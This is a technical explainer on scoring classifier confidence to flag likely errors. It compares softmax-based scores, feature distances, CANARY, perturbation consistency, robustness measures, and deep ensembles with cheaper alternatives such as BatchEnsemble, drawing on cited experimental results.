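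### A check before adopting an augmentation

The builder can find out what an augmentation does to the flags with a controlled comparison:

1. Train the classifier with and without the augmentation, at least three times each with different random seeds, and change nothing else. If the final system will be an ensemble, compare ensembles.
2. Compute the planned confidence score on the same validation images for every run. Record accuracy, AUROC and AUGRC, and add ECE if people will read the scores as probabilities.
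3. Set each system's threshold to give the intended coverage and count the errors that get through. With 5,000 validation images and 80% coverage, an increase from 40 accepted errors to 55 matters, but only if it recurs across the training runs.
4. Repeat the count on the real rare cases set aside earlier, on shifted images, and on OOD inputs if the system will meet them.
5. Save the network at several points in training and compare those too. Zhu's group found that the ranking of errors can deteriorate late in training while accuracy is still rising.

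If the augmented system lets more errors through at the intended coverage, logit normalisation is the easiest fix to try, especially after label smoothing. The next options are to turn off the soft labels but keep the label-preserving transformations, or to use flat-minima training. If none of these brings the number of unflagged errors back down, the accuracy gain is probably not worth it in a system that relies on its flags.

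## Scores from a single trained model

After training the network, the builder needs a confidence score. The scores that take the least compute use only the logits and internal features the network already computes for each input. They require no retraining, so the builder can compare several on the same validation images.

### Scores from the logits

The MSP uses the top class's probability. The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits:

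$$\gamma = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$$

In a softmax classifier, $e^{\gamma}$ is the ratio of the two highest probabilities. Entropy takes all the classes into account:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy $H$ of the predicted class probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely, so the confidence score is $-H$.

These three scores always rank predictions in the same order when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are more. Suppose the three most likely classes for one digit have probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and those for another have 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27. The first digit has the higher MSP and the lower entropy, but the second has the larger margin. If the probabilities are accurate, the MSP gives the right order, because the first prediction has a 50% chance of being right and the second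 has a 45% chance.

All three are suited to ordinary errors, where the network hesitates between trained classes. The energy score was designed for OOD inputs:

$$s_{\text{energy}} = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

The energy score approximates the largest logit, and its use assumes that familiar inputs produce larger logits. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest logit minus the energy score, so the energy score retains information about the overall level of the logits that the MSP discards.

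That makes the energy score a poor guide to ambiguity. If a model gives a hooked downstroke a logit of 10 for both "1" and "7" and 0 for the other eight digits, the MSP is 0.50 and the energy score is 10.7. A clear 3 with a logit of 6 for "3" and 0 for the rest has an MSP of 0.98 but an energy score of 6.0, so a threshold on the energy score would flag the clear digit before the ambiguous one.

### Distances in the network's features

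A network represents each image as a list of numbers, called features, just before it computes the logits. ViT-B/16, for example, has 768 features. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features, so features far from those of the training images suggest an unfamiliar input.

The Mahalanobis distance compares the features $\phi(x)$ with the average features $\mu_c$ of each class:

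$$d(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely the training features spread around their class averages. Dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images hardly vary. If the typical spread is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 in the first and 25 in the second. The formula works best if the features of each class form a cloud of roughly the same shape.

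Nearest-neighbour scores don't make that assumption. They measure the distance to, say, the hundredth-closest training image, but the system has to store the training features and search them.

Both distances are better at detecting the bug on the page than the hooked downstroke, which may lie close to many genuine 1s and 7s. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, using two networks trained to classify CIFAR-100. On ViT-B/16, a Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-100 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.84 for the MSP. It separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.72, compared with 0.90 for the MSP.

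The advantage on unfamiliar images depended on the network. On VGG16, an older design, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.69 on the scenes, below the MSP's 0.84. A version that combined distances from several layers reached 0.99 on both networks when Capelli and colleagues tuned it on other images from the scene dataset. When they tuned it on images of house numbers instead, it still scored 0.99 on VGG16 but only 0.03 on ViT-B/16, where it ranked almost every scene as more familiar than the familiar images. A builder who tunes a detector on one kind of OOD input should therefore test it on another.

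### Why the MSP is hard to beat

In 2023, Jaeger and colleagues introduced the FD-Shifts benchmark in *A call to reflect on evaluation practices for failure detection in image classification*. Shin and Kim cite it as evidence that no other score computed from the logits consistently beats the MSP at finding errors.

Newer comparisons mostly agree. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tested four networks on three sets of photographs and one of retinal scans. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared scores for networks that recognise human actions in video. The table shows the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, and it includes two of Liu's four datasets. "Max logit" uses the largest logit as the score.

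| Score | Kalita and Singh, average | HMDB51 videos | Kinetics-600 videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| Entropy | 0.870 | 0.879 | 0.869 |
| Max logit | 0.804 | 0.857 | 0.813 |
| Energy | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.801 |

The logit margin, which only Kalita and Singh tested, reached 0.874. On Liu's third dataset, entropy did slightly better than the MSP, and energy did much worse than both. On the fourth, all four scores were within half a point of each other. The differences between the MSP, margin and entropy are too small to matter much, but energy and max logit are usually worse.

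Energy did better at its intended task. When Liu and colleagues tested networks trained on HMDB51 with unfamiliar videos from four other datasets, energy had an average AUROC of 0.926, compared with 0.901 for the MSP. But on 14 CIFAR-10 networks, Kalita and Singh found the two scores nearly equal, at about 0.89 on house numbers and 0.85 on CIFAR-100 images.

Feature distances vary far more from one network to another. In Shin and Kim's tests, which average over 77 corruptions and natural shifts of ImageNet, some were worse than guessing at finding errors:

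| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbours, all classes | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| TrustScore | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |

TrustScore also uses nearest neighbours, but it checks whether they agree with the predicted class. This makes it much more relevant to detecting errors, though it still performs worse than the MSP on all three networks.

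The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is a strong score partly because it would be the ideal score for finding errors if the network's probabilities were correct. They are not, but an alternative can only outperform the MSP if it contains information about how those probabilities are wrong.

Shin and Kim suggest why feature distances add so little to the MSP. Training leads the network to encode class differences in the directions that determine the logits, so a distance that measures how well an image fits its class largely repeats the MSP. On ViT-B/16, measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to all classes raised the distance score's AUROC by 5.6 points, but the gain shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the score with the MSP.

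### CANARY, step by step

Shin and Kim designed CANARY to keep only the part of the features that the MSP does not cover. CANARY leaves the trained network unchanged and uses the network's features for the training images that the network classifies correctly.

1. **Remove the main feature directions.** Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the features vary most. CANARY removes the top 512, on the assumption that these carry most of the class information. With average features $\mu$ and the removed directions as the columns of $V$, the remainder is

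$$r(x) = (I - VV^\top)(\phi(x)-\mu)$$

For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the 768 directions.

2. **Measure the distance to the predicted class.** If the network predicts "heron", CANARY compares the image's remainder with those of the correctly classified training herons. The distance $d(x)$ is to the hundredth-nearest one.

3. **Convert both scores to percentiles.** Let $F(d)$ be the share of correctly classified validation images whose distance is no greater than $d$. The distance score is $s_r = 1 - F(d)$, so an image farther out than 98% of them gets 0.02. The MSP score $s_m$ is the share of the same images whose MSP is no higher.

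4. **Combine them.** The final score is

$$S(x) = w\,\ln s_m(x) + (1-w)\,\ln s_r(x)$$

The builder chooses the weight $w$ that gives the highest AUROC on ordinary validation data.

For example, if $w = 0.9$, an image with $s_m = 0.45$ and $s_r = 0.02$ gets −1.11, while one with $s_m = 0.40$ and $s_r = 0.50$ gets −0.89. The first has the higher MSP but the lower final score because it is very unusual for its predicted class. An image farther out than every validation image has $s_r = 0$, whose logarithm is undefined, so an implementation needs a small minimum value for $s_r$.

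Shin and Kim motivate the method partly by arguing that, around any given image, a small change to the features affects the MSP only if it has a component along one particular direction. On ViT-B/16, this leaves 767 directions in which the MSP hardly changes. But the same is true of any smooth single-number score, including CANARY's. Shin and Kim accept that the argument doesn't show which of those directions help to find errors, and they rely on experiments for that.

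In those experiments, CANARY matched or beat the MSP in 382 of 385 cases, as noted earlier. The gains were largest where the MSP was weak. The best evidence comes from two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. The version with the better MSP gained 0.08 AUROC points on average over the shifts, and the other gained 0.42. The chosen weight also varied with the strength of the MSP, from 0.95 on networks with a strong MSP down to 0.70 on EfficientNet-B4.

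Shin and Kim ran these tests on their own method, and other scores did better in a few of them. On a CIFAR-100 network, CANARY raised AUROC from 0.792 to 0.796, but a score based on the distance to the boundary between classes reached 0.801. But that score did worse than the MSP on most of the ImageNet shifts, so CANARY's main advantage may be that it rarely makes detection worse. It also adds only about 50 microseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

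CANARY can't catch an image that looks typical of the wrong class in every feature direction. It also needs enough training images per class. A class with 41 examples, like the rarest genetic disorder in Liao's study of faces, has no hundredth-nearest neighbour. The builder could use a closer neighbour, but would have to test whether the gains remain.

### Altering the input

Another approach is to alter the input slightly and run the network again. If rotating an image of a digit by two degrees changes the prediction from 7 to 1, the original prediction seems unreliable. Test-time augmentation averages the predictions over several altered versions of the input, while a consistency score measures how much the predictions change.

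Kalita and Singh studied a consistency score based on six mild changes to an image: rotation, blur, noise, increased brightness, increased contrast, and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two numbers: the share of altered versions that keep the original label, and one minus the average change in the top probability. If five of the six versions keep the label and the top probability changes by 0.08 on average, the score is $(0.833 + 0.92)/2 = 0.877$.

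This score was worse than the MSP at finding errors on unaltered test images. Kalita and Singh first tested "frozen" convolutional networks, which keep their pretrained weights and learn only a new final layer. The average AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for the MSP, a gap of 0.057 (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. On networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the gap was 0.016.

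Their explanation begins with the logit margin. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the logits when the input changes. For the label to change, a rival class has to make up the whole margin:

$$\Delta_{\text{rival}} - \Delta_{\text{top}} \ge \gamma$$

For a given overall size of $\Delta$, the left side is largest when the rival's logit rises and the top logit falls by the same amount. A changed label therefore implies

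$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the margin is 4, the label can't change unless the logits move by at least 2.83.

The system can compute the margin before it alters the image. Repeating the prediction on altered copies therefore adds information only if the logits of wrong answers move differently from those of right answers with similar original logits. Kalita and Singh tested this by grouping images with similar margins. Within the groups, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. A changed label is mostly a sign of a small margin, which the system could have flagged without altering the image.

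A stable answer can also be wrong. On the retinal scans, one network was right 63% of the time but kept its label for 91% of the altered versions. It misread most scans of one disease, which had few examples in its training data, and those wrong answers were as stable as its other answers.

Developers can also use the inequality to choose a margin threshold. They measure how far the six changes move the logits on a set of unlabelled images, then set the threshold high enough that almost none of that movement could change the label of an image above it. Kalita and Singh set theirs so that at most 5% of new images from the same source should both exceed it and change label. In the worst of 84 runs, 0.3% did. About 23% of images exceeded the threshold, and the model classified 98.9% of those correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. The guarantee covers only label changes, not errors, and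 does not hold under distribution shift.

### When altered inputs help

Consistency did help when noise had already distorted the logits. On CIFAR-10 images with four kinds of added noise, it beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC. Blurring was the most useful single augmentation, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

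On blurred images, however, consistency was about 0.04 worse than the margin, and over all 19 corruptions it was slightly worse than the MSP. A builder who expects a noisy sensor could use consistency, but it is a poor default when the shift is unknown. Kalita and Singh also trained a model to combine consistency with the ordinary confidence scores. This model improved AUROC on noisy images by 0.13 when its training data included labelled images with the same noise, but by only 0.002 when it was trained only on other families of corruption.

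Consistency can also detect adversarial inputs that make a network confident in a wrong answer. At the smallest attack strength, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the MSP. An attacker who knew about the check could make attacked images look more stable than clean ones, but at the next strength up, only 6% of those attacks still changed the prediction.

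Averaging the predictions worked better than counting disagreements. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939 on ordinary images, compared with 0.920 for the MSP. On 13 networks where only a new final layer was trained on CIFAR-10, averaging and the MSP both scored 0.865, while agreement between the same altered copies scored 0.742. If the system can make several predictions per image, it is better to average them, although the gain needs checking on the network in question.

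### Altering the model instead

Robustness quantification keeps the input fixed and measures how wrong the model could be before its answer changed. Detavernier and De Bock argue that this complements uncertainty scores. Their claim seems to conflict with Kalita and Singh's result, but the two studies use different kinds of models.

They study generative classifiers, which estimate the joint probability $P(c, f)$ of a class $c$ and a set of features $f$, such as the entries in a patient's record. One robustness measure mixes the learned distribution $P$ with an arbitrary distribution $Q$:

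$$(1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

The robustness of a prediction is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which some choice of $Q$ can change it. The most damaging $Q$ puts all its probability on this patient's features together with the runner-up class. If $\delta$ is the joint probability of the top class minus that of the runner-up, the prediction can change once $\varepsilon$ reaches

$$r = \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}$$

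This measure depends on both how common the input is and how clear the answer is. Suppose 4% of patients have a certain combination of symptoms, and the model gives its two possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The joint probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01, so the robustness is about 0.02. Another combination occurs in 0.04% of patients, and the model gives its two possible diagnoses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The prediction for this combination has a much higher MSP, but its robustness is only about 0.0004.

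A "local" measure changes the model's individual parameters instead. It has no simple formula, but *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests* (2026) reduces the calculation to finding the first zero of a non-increasing function, which standard search methods do quickly. The measure should also be sensitive to rare inputs, because adding 0.01 to a feature's probability makes little difference if the probability was 0.5 but multiplies it by eleven if it was 0.001.

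Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness and uncertainty*, found that neither robustness scores nor uncertainty scores were clearly better. They combined the two by ranking the predictions by each score and taking a weighted average of the ranks. On a breast cancer dataset, the accuracy of accepted predictions, averaged over all coverages, was 0.9968 with entropy, 0.9961 with robustness and 0.9978 with the combination.

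Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the comparison to two kinds of generative classifier on 14 small tabular datasets. Local robustness was the best single score on six datasets with one classifier and seven with the other. When they trained the first classifier on just 50 examples with a fifth of the feature values corrupted, local robustness was the best single score on nine datasets, which supports their view that it is most useful when the model is likely to be wrong.

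Their evidence for combining the scores is weaker. They report that the combination wins in most cases, but they count ties as wins. Across their 56 comparisons, the combination beat both of its component scores in 15, tied with the better one in 26 and did worse than the better one in 15. In every tie, the fitted weighting used only one score, so the two weren't actually combined.

*Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (Lassance and De Bock, 2026) proposes a robustness measure for any classifier that outputs probabilities, including an ordinary neural network. The measure depends only on the ratio of the two highest probabilities. In a softmax classifier, the logarithm of that ratio is the logit margin, so the measure ranks predictions in the same order as the margin. Kalita and Singh found the margin about as good as the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so there is little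 reason to expect this measure to improve on the MSP for such networks.

The apparent conflict may arise because a generative classifier estimates how common an input is, and its robustness scores use that information. An ordinary neural network estimates only the probability of each class given the input, so its margin is a poor indicator of whether the input is rare. For such a network, a distance like CANARY's is more promising to combine with the MSP. Detavernier and De Bock suggest extending local robustness to image classifiers, but they tested it only on tabular data.

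## Ensembles and their cheaper substitutes

A score computed from one trained network depends on that network's weights, which depend partly on chance. The same network trained again from different random starting weights will fit the training data about as well but disagree with the first version on some new inputs. A deep ensemble uses these disagreements as a further sign of error. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced the method in 2017, and it ranked predictions best in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments.

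### How a deep ensemble works

1. Set up $M$ networks, often five, with the same design. Give each one the full training set, but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples.
2. Train each network separately.
3. Run every network on each new input and average their probabilities:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_k^{(m)}$$

4. Compute a confidence score from the average, usually its MSP, and measure how much the members disagree.

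In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of small language models, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that varying only the starting weights, or only the order of examples, gives most of the benefit of ensembling. They cite Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of why averaging helps. In this theory, several features may each be enough to identify a class, such as the flat top or the slanted stem of a 7, and a network that has learned one gains little from learning the others. Networks with different random starting weights learn different features, and averaging their predictions uses all of them.

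### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The entropy of the averaged prediction measures the ensemble's total uncertainty. Since $\bar p_k$ is the average of the members' probabilities,

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_k^{(m)} \ln \bar p_k$$

Replacing $\ln \bar p_k$ with $\ln p_k^{(m)} - \ln\bigl(p_k^{(m)}/\bar p_k\bigr)$ splits this into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\bigl(p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}\bigl(p^{(m)}\,\|\,\bar p\bigr)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

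The mutual information measures how much learning which member made the prediction reduces uncertainty about the label, on average. It is zero only if all the members give the same probabilities. Researchers often treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose an ensemble of three networks must classify each of two images as "1" or "7". Entropies are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

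| Input | Members' probabilities | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50, 50/50, 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 90/10, 10/90, 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.448 | 0.245 |

For input B, the two confident members each have an entropy of 0.325 and the third has 0.693, which gives the average of 0.448.

The system should flag both images, because the averaged prediction is no better than a coin toss in either case. All three networks are uncertain about image A, so more training digits like it probably won't help. A sharper scan might help, as might a clerk who can read the rest of the address. On image B, two networks are confident of opposite answers, which suggests that the training data does not determine the answer. The builder should check whether the image is of an unfamiliar kind, then label similar ones and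 add them to the training set.

Mutual information is a poor confidence score by itself. It is zero for image A, and it would also be zero for an image that all three networks gave a 99% chance of being a 7. A threshold on mutual information would accept both. Flagging images by the MSP of the averaged prediction is safer, and mutual information can then help decide how to handle the flagged images.

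### What disagreement measures

Disagreement also has an exact link to the benefit of averaging. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, use the multiclass Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the class probabilities and the true label. For any input and any true label,

$$\text{average member Brier} - \text{ensemble Brier} = \sum_k \text{Var}_m\bigl(p_k^{(m)}\bigr)$$

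On image B, the members' average Brier score is 0.713 and the ensemble's is 0.5. The difference, 0.213, is the variance. Because variance is never negative, the ensemble's Brier score can never be worse than its members' average. Its accuracy can be, however. Suppose there are two classes and three networks give the correct one probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. Two of the networks are right, but the average probability is 0.43, so the ensemble is wrong.

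Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, asked what the mutual information estimates in frequentist terms, that is, in terms of how predictions would vary if someone repeated the whole procedure. Their approximation for two classes is

$$\text{mutual information} \approx \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{2p(1-p)}$$

The same variation gives a larger value when the true probability $p$ is close to 0 or 1. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives about 0.005 nats at $p = 0.5$ and 0.026 at $p = 0.95$.

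A model's predictions can vary because the training data could have been a different sample or because training itself is random. To separate the two, Jain and Bates randomly reweighted the training examples several times and trained an ensemble on each reweighted set. On four tasks with images and news articles, the variation due to the data was 0.21 to 0.55 times as large as the variation due to training. An ordinary deep ensemble gave estimates close to the variation due to training, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96. It misses roughly a sixth to a third of the total variation because all its members use the same data. The theory also assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities, so it does not cover errors that every version of the network would make.

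### A test on El Niño forecasts

Disagreement between ensemble members can reveal a distribution shift that the members' own uncertainty does not. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks to forecast El Niño, the recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, in climate simulations. Each network used three months of ocean and wind data to predict which of four phases the Pacific would be in during each of the next 24 months. The researchers trained one ensemble only on the simulated years 1850 to 1949, then tested it on years up to 2098 under a strong warming scenario.

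The members' forecasts got worse during the 21st century, and their disagreement began to rise around 2040. Disagreement was lower in the ensembles trained on later years, as expected if it reflects a lack of training data. The members' average entropy was much less informative. It rose somewhat for forecasts a few months ahead but fell for those more than about ten months ahead, so the networks became slightly more confident as their long-range forecasts got worse.

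Disagreement was less good at showing which forecasts would fail. It rose by similar amounts whatever phase the Pacific was in at the start, but errors grew most for forecasts that began in La Niña, the cool phase. The results support using disagreement to detect changed conditions more than to rank individual predictions.

### Why members can agree on a wrong answer

The errors of networks in an ensemble are far from independent, because the networks learn from the same examples with the same labels. If five networks each misclassified 5% of digits independently, all five would be wrong on the same digit only about three times in ten million. Starting the networks from different random weights makes them differ only where the training data leaves the answer open. If every crossed stroke in the training digits belongs to a 4, every network can learn that a crossed stroke means 4. All five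 will then misclassify a barred seven with high confidence, and the mutual information will be close to zero.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single network correctly classified 55.8% of the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images and a deep ensemble 57.5%, so averaging removed only about one error in 26.

One way to make the members differ is to give each a different random sample of the training data. This works well for simpler models such as decision trees, but it can make an ensemble of large neural networks worse, partly because each member sees fewer distinct examples. Another way is to train each new member more heavily on the examples that earlier members got wrong. As *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, this fails when the earlier networks make few or no mistakes on the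 training data, and finding a general way to make members differ usefully is still an open problem.

### Would one larger network do as well?

Five networks take about five times as much computation as one. Abe's group argued in 2022 that using the same computation for one larger network would give the same benefits. They agreed that an ensemble performs better than its individual members, but doubted that disagreement among the members was the reason for its better uncertainty estimates.

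Abe and colleagues first tested 13 ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. As expected, the members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But when the researchers compared images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the extra disagreement almost disappeared. They therefore warn against treating disagreement as a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

They then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of about the same overall performance. The ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. Ensembles also had no effective robustness, meaning they did no better on shifted images than single networks with the same results on ordinary images. This held for accuracy, Brier score and calibration,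 even when the ensembles combined networks of different designs. The main experiments did not test how well the scores ranked right answers above wrong ones, which matters most for flagging unreliable predictions.

Later theoretical work gives the argument some support. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied random feature models, which resemble neural networks in which only the last layer learns. They proved that when each model has more features than there are training examples, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. Disagreement then measures how far a small model's predictions are from those of the infinitely wide one, not how much data is missing. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) reached a related result: for a fixed total number of parameters,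 error falls fastest when the parameters go into larger models rather than more models. Neither result settles the question for deep networks, whose earlier layers also learn. Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on the 2022 study, so the first paper isn't an independent check.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Kim's group, who trained language models on only 200 million tokens (words or parts of words). They extrapolated from four model sizes and estimated that a single model's loss would never fall below 3.43, however large the model. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better, and the estimated limit for larger ensembles was 3.34. Choosing training settings to suit the ensemble lowered that estimate to 3.27. These limits come from fitted curves, but the gap is much larger than the variation of up to 0.02 between repeated runs. The experiment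 measured loss and did not test how well ensembles detect errors.

Some results on shifted images contradict Abe's. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* cites work by Zhang and Bottou (2023) in which an ensemble of small networks clearly beat one larger network on shifted data, although the two did about equally well on ordinary data. It also cites a 2026 study by Mandal and colleagues that supports Abe's results, since training the individual members better helped more than adding members.

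The El Niño results are relevant to Abe's first test. For forecasts a few months ahead, where the outcome is fairly predictable, disagreement and average member entropy tended to rise together, much as on CIFAR-10. For long-range forecasts the correlation reversed, and disagreement provided information that the members' own uncertainty did not. Disagreement may therefore be more useful when the data is noisy. But McAfee and Barnes did not compare their ensembles with a larger network, so they cannot tell whether one would have done as well.

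For someone building a system, the fair comparison is between an ensemble and the best single network that takes the same compute to run. A larger pretrained network, if one is available, may well perform better than the ensemble. An ensemble is probably the better choice when the training set is small and increasing network size no longer improves results.

### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods are designed to provide the benefits of an ensemble with little more than one network. The table gives their approximate computational requirements, where $M$ is the number of members or repeated predictions.

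| Method | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $M$ full training runs | $M$ runs, $M$ sets of weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One run | $M$ runs, one set of weights |
| BatchEnsemble | One shared network, with up to $M$ times the computation | $M$ members in one batch, little more than one set of weights |
| Last-layer ensemble | One run, plus $M$ small layers | One run, plus $M$ small layers |
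| Laplace approximation (last layer) | One run, plus a curvature calculation | One run, plus $M$ samples of the last layer |
| Evidential network | One run with a special loss | One run |

**Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. All the units are normally on during prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave dropout on, repeat the prediction several times and treat the results like those of an ensemble. Many networks already train with dropout, so this often needs no retraining. The main criticism is that every repetition is a variation on one trained solution, while separately trained networks can reach quite different ones. How much the predictions disagree also depends on the dropout rate, which the builder sets by hand. In *Evaluating Prediction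 Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) predicted Californian house prices. On ordinary test data, Monte Carlo dropout gave 13 times as much epistemic uncertainty as a deep ensemble, although the two methods were about equally accurate.

**BatchEnsemble.** Wen, Tran and Ba introduced this method in 2020. All the members share one weight matrix $W$ in each layer, and member $i$ adjusts it with two short lists of numbers, $r_i$ and $s_i$:

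$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top$$

BatchEnsemble multiplies the weight in row $a$ and column $b$ by the $a$-th number in $r_i$ and the $b$-th number in $s_i$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Four separate networks would need four times as many, while BatchEnsemble with four members adds only 4,096 numbers, or 1.6%. Critics object that such small adjustments may leave the members nearly identical.

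**Last-layer ensembles.** One network computes the features, and several final layers turn them into logits. This takes very little extra compute, but every member uses the same features. If those features don't capture the bar on a seven, none of the final layers can use it. With the usual loss, a single final layer also has no separate solutions, so different random starts lead to almost the same predictions if training runs to the end. To make different predictions, the members need different data or at least one extra hidden layer each.

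**The Laplace approximation.** This method estimates how far a trained network's weights could move before the training loss rose noticeably. It assumes that the plausible weights $w$ follow a normal distribution around the trained weights $\hat w$:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(\hat w,\; H^{-1}\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. The more steeply the loss curves, the more tightly the data constrains the weights. The system draws several sets of weights from this distribution and averages their predictions. For a network with 11 million weights, $H$ would have over 100 trillion entries, so builders use a simplified version or apply the method to the last layer only. The approximation also covers only the region around a single solution. McAfee and Barnes make this objection to variational inference, a related method that usually fits a normal distribution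 too.

**Evidential networks.** The evidential adversarial training described earlier is one version of this idea. With $\alpha_k$ again standing for the evidence for class $k$ plus 1, a common measure of epistemic uncertainty for $K$ classes is

$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

With two classes and no evidence for either, the probabilities are 50/50 and $u$ is 1. With 50 units of evidence for each, the probabilities are still 50/50 but $u$ is about 0.02. One network can therefore distinguish an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one in a single run. But training examples are labeled only with the correct class, not the correct amount of evidence, so the choice of loss largely determines how much evidence the network outputs. McAfee and Barnes note that these networks do well on benchmarks, but they cite studies in which the epistemic uncertainty did not change properly with the amount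 of training data.

A builder can also train a full ensemble and then distil it by training one network to reproduce its averaged predictions. Kim's group distilled eight models into one and kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement in loss. An ordinary distilled network doesn't show how much the ensemble's members disagreed. Some versions also learn to reproduce the disagreement, but according to McAfee and Barnes they do so poorly on inputs far from the training data, where knowing the disagreement would be most useful.

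### The dispute over BatchEnsemble

Two studies from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about BatchEnsemble. Zamyatin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on ordinary images, heavily corrupted images and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the trained classes. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Mutual information, ordinary | Mutual information, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers |
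|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | – | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.037 | 0.176 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble did no better than the single network, and its members made nearly the same predictions even on corrupted images. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weights were almost identical. Zamyatin's group acknowledge that the original BatchEnsemble paper reported much better results, with larger networks and three to five times as much training.

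Blørstad and colleagues tested BatchEnsemble on five tabular datasets and two time series, using small networks and ten members. It roughly matched deep ensembles in accuracy and in the quality of its uncertainty estimates. They also ranked predictions by uncertainty and measured performance at different levels of coverage. On a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, BatchEnsemble had the highest accuracy at every coverage, followed by the deep ensemble. On the other two classification datasets, all the methods, including a single network, did about equally well, so the census dataset was the only classification task that revealed a difference in how well the methods find errors.

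Blørstad's group suggest that BatchEnsemble performs poorly with convolutional networks, the usual design for images, because these already reuse weights across the whole image. They concede that this does not explain the result of the digit test, which used an ordinary layered network.

Layer size may be another reason. Blørstad's networks had hidden layers of 32 units. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 shared weights, and ten members add 960 numbers of their own, so the members can differ much more than in the 512-unit layer above. But the census results suggest that the gain there didn't come from disagreement. BatchEnsemble's mutual information was only 0.007, compared with 0.027 for the deep ensemble, and its predictions were still better. Sharing weights may have made the network more accurate.

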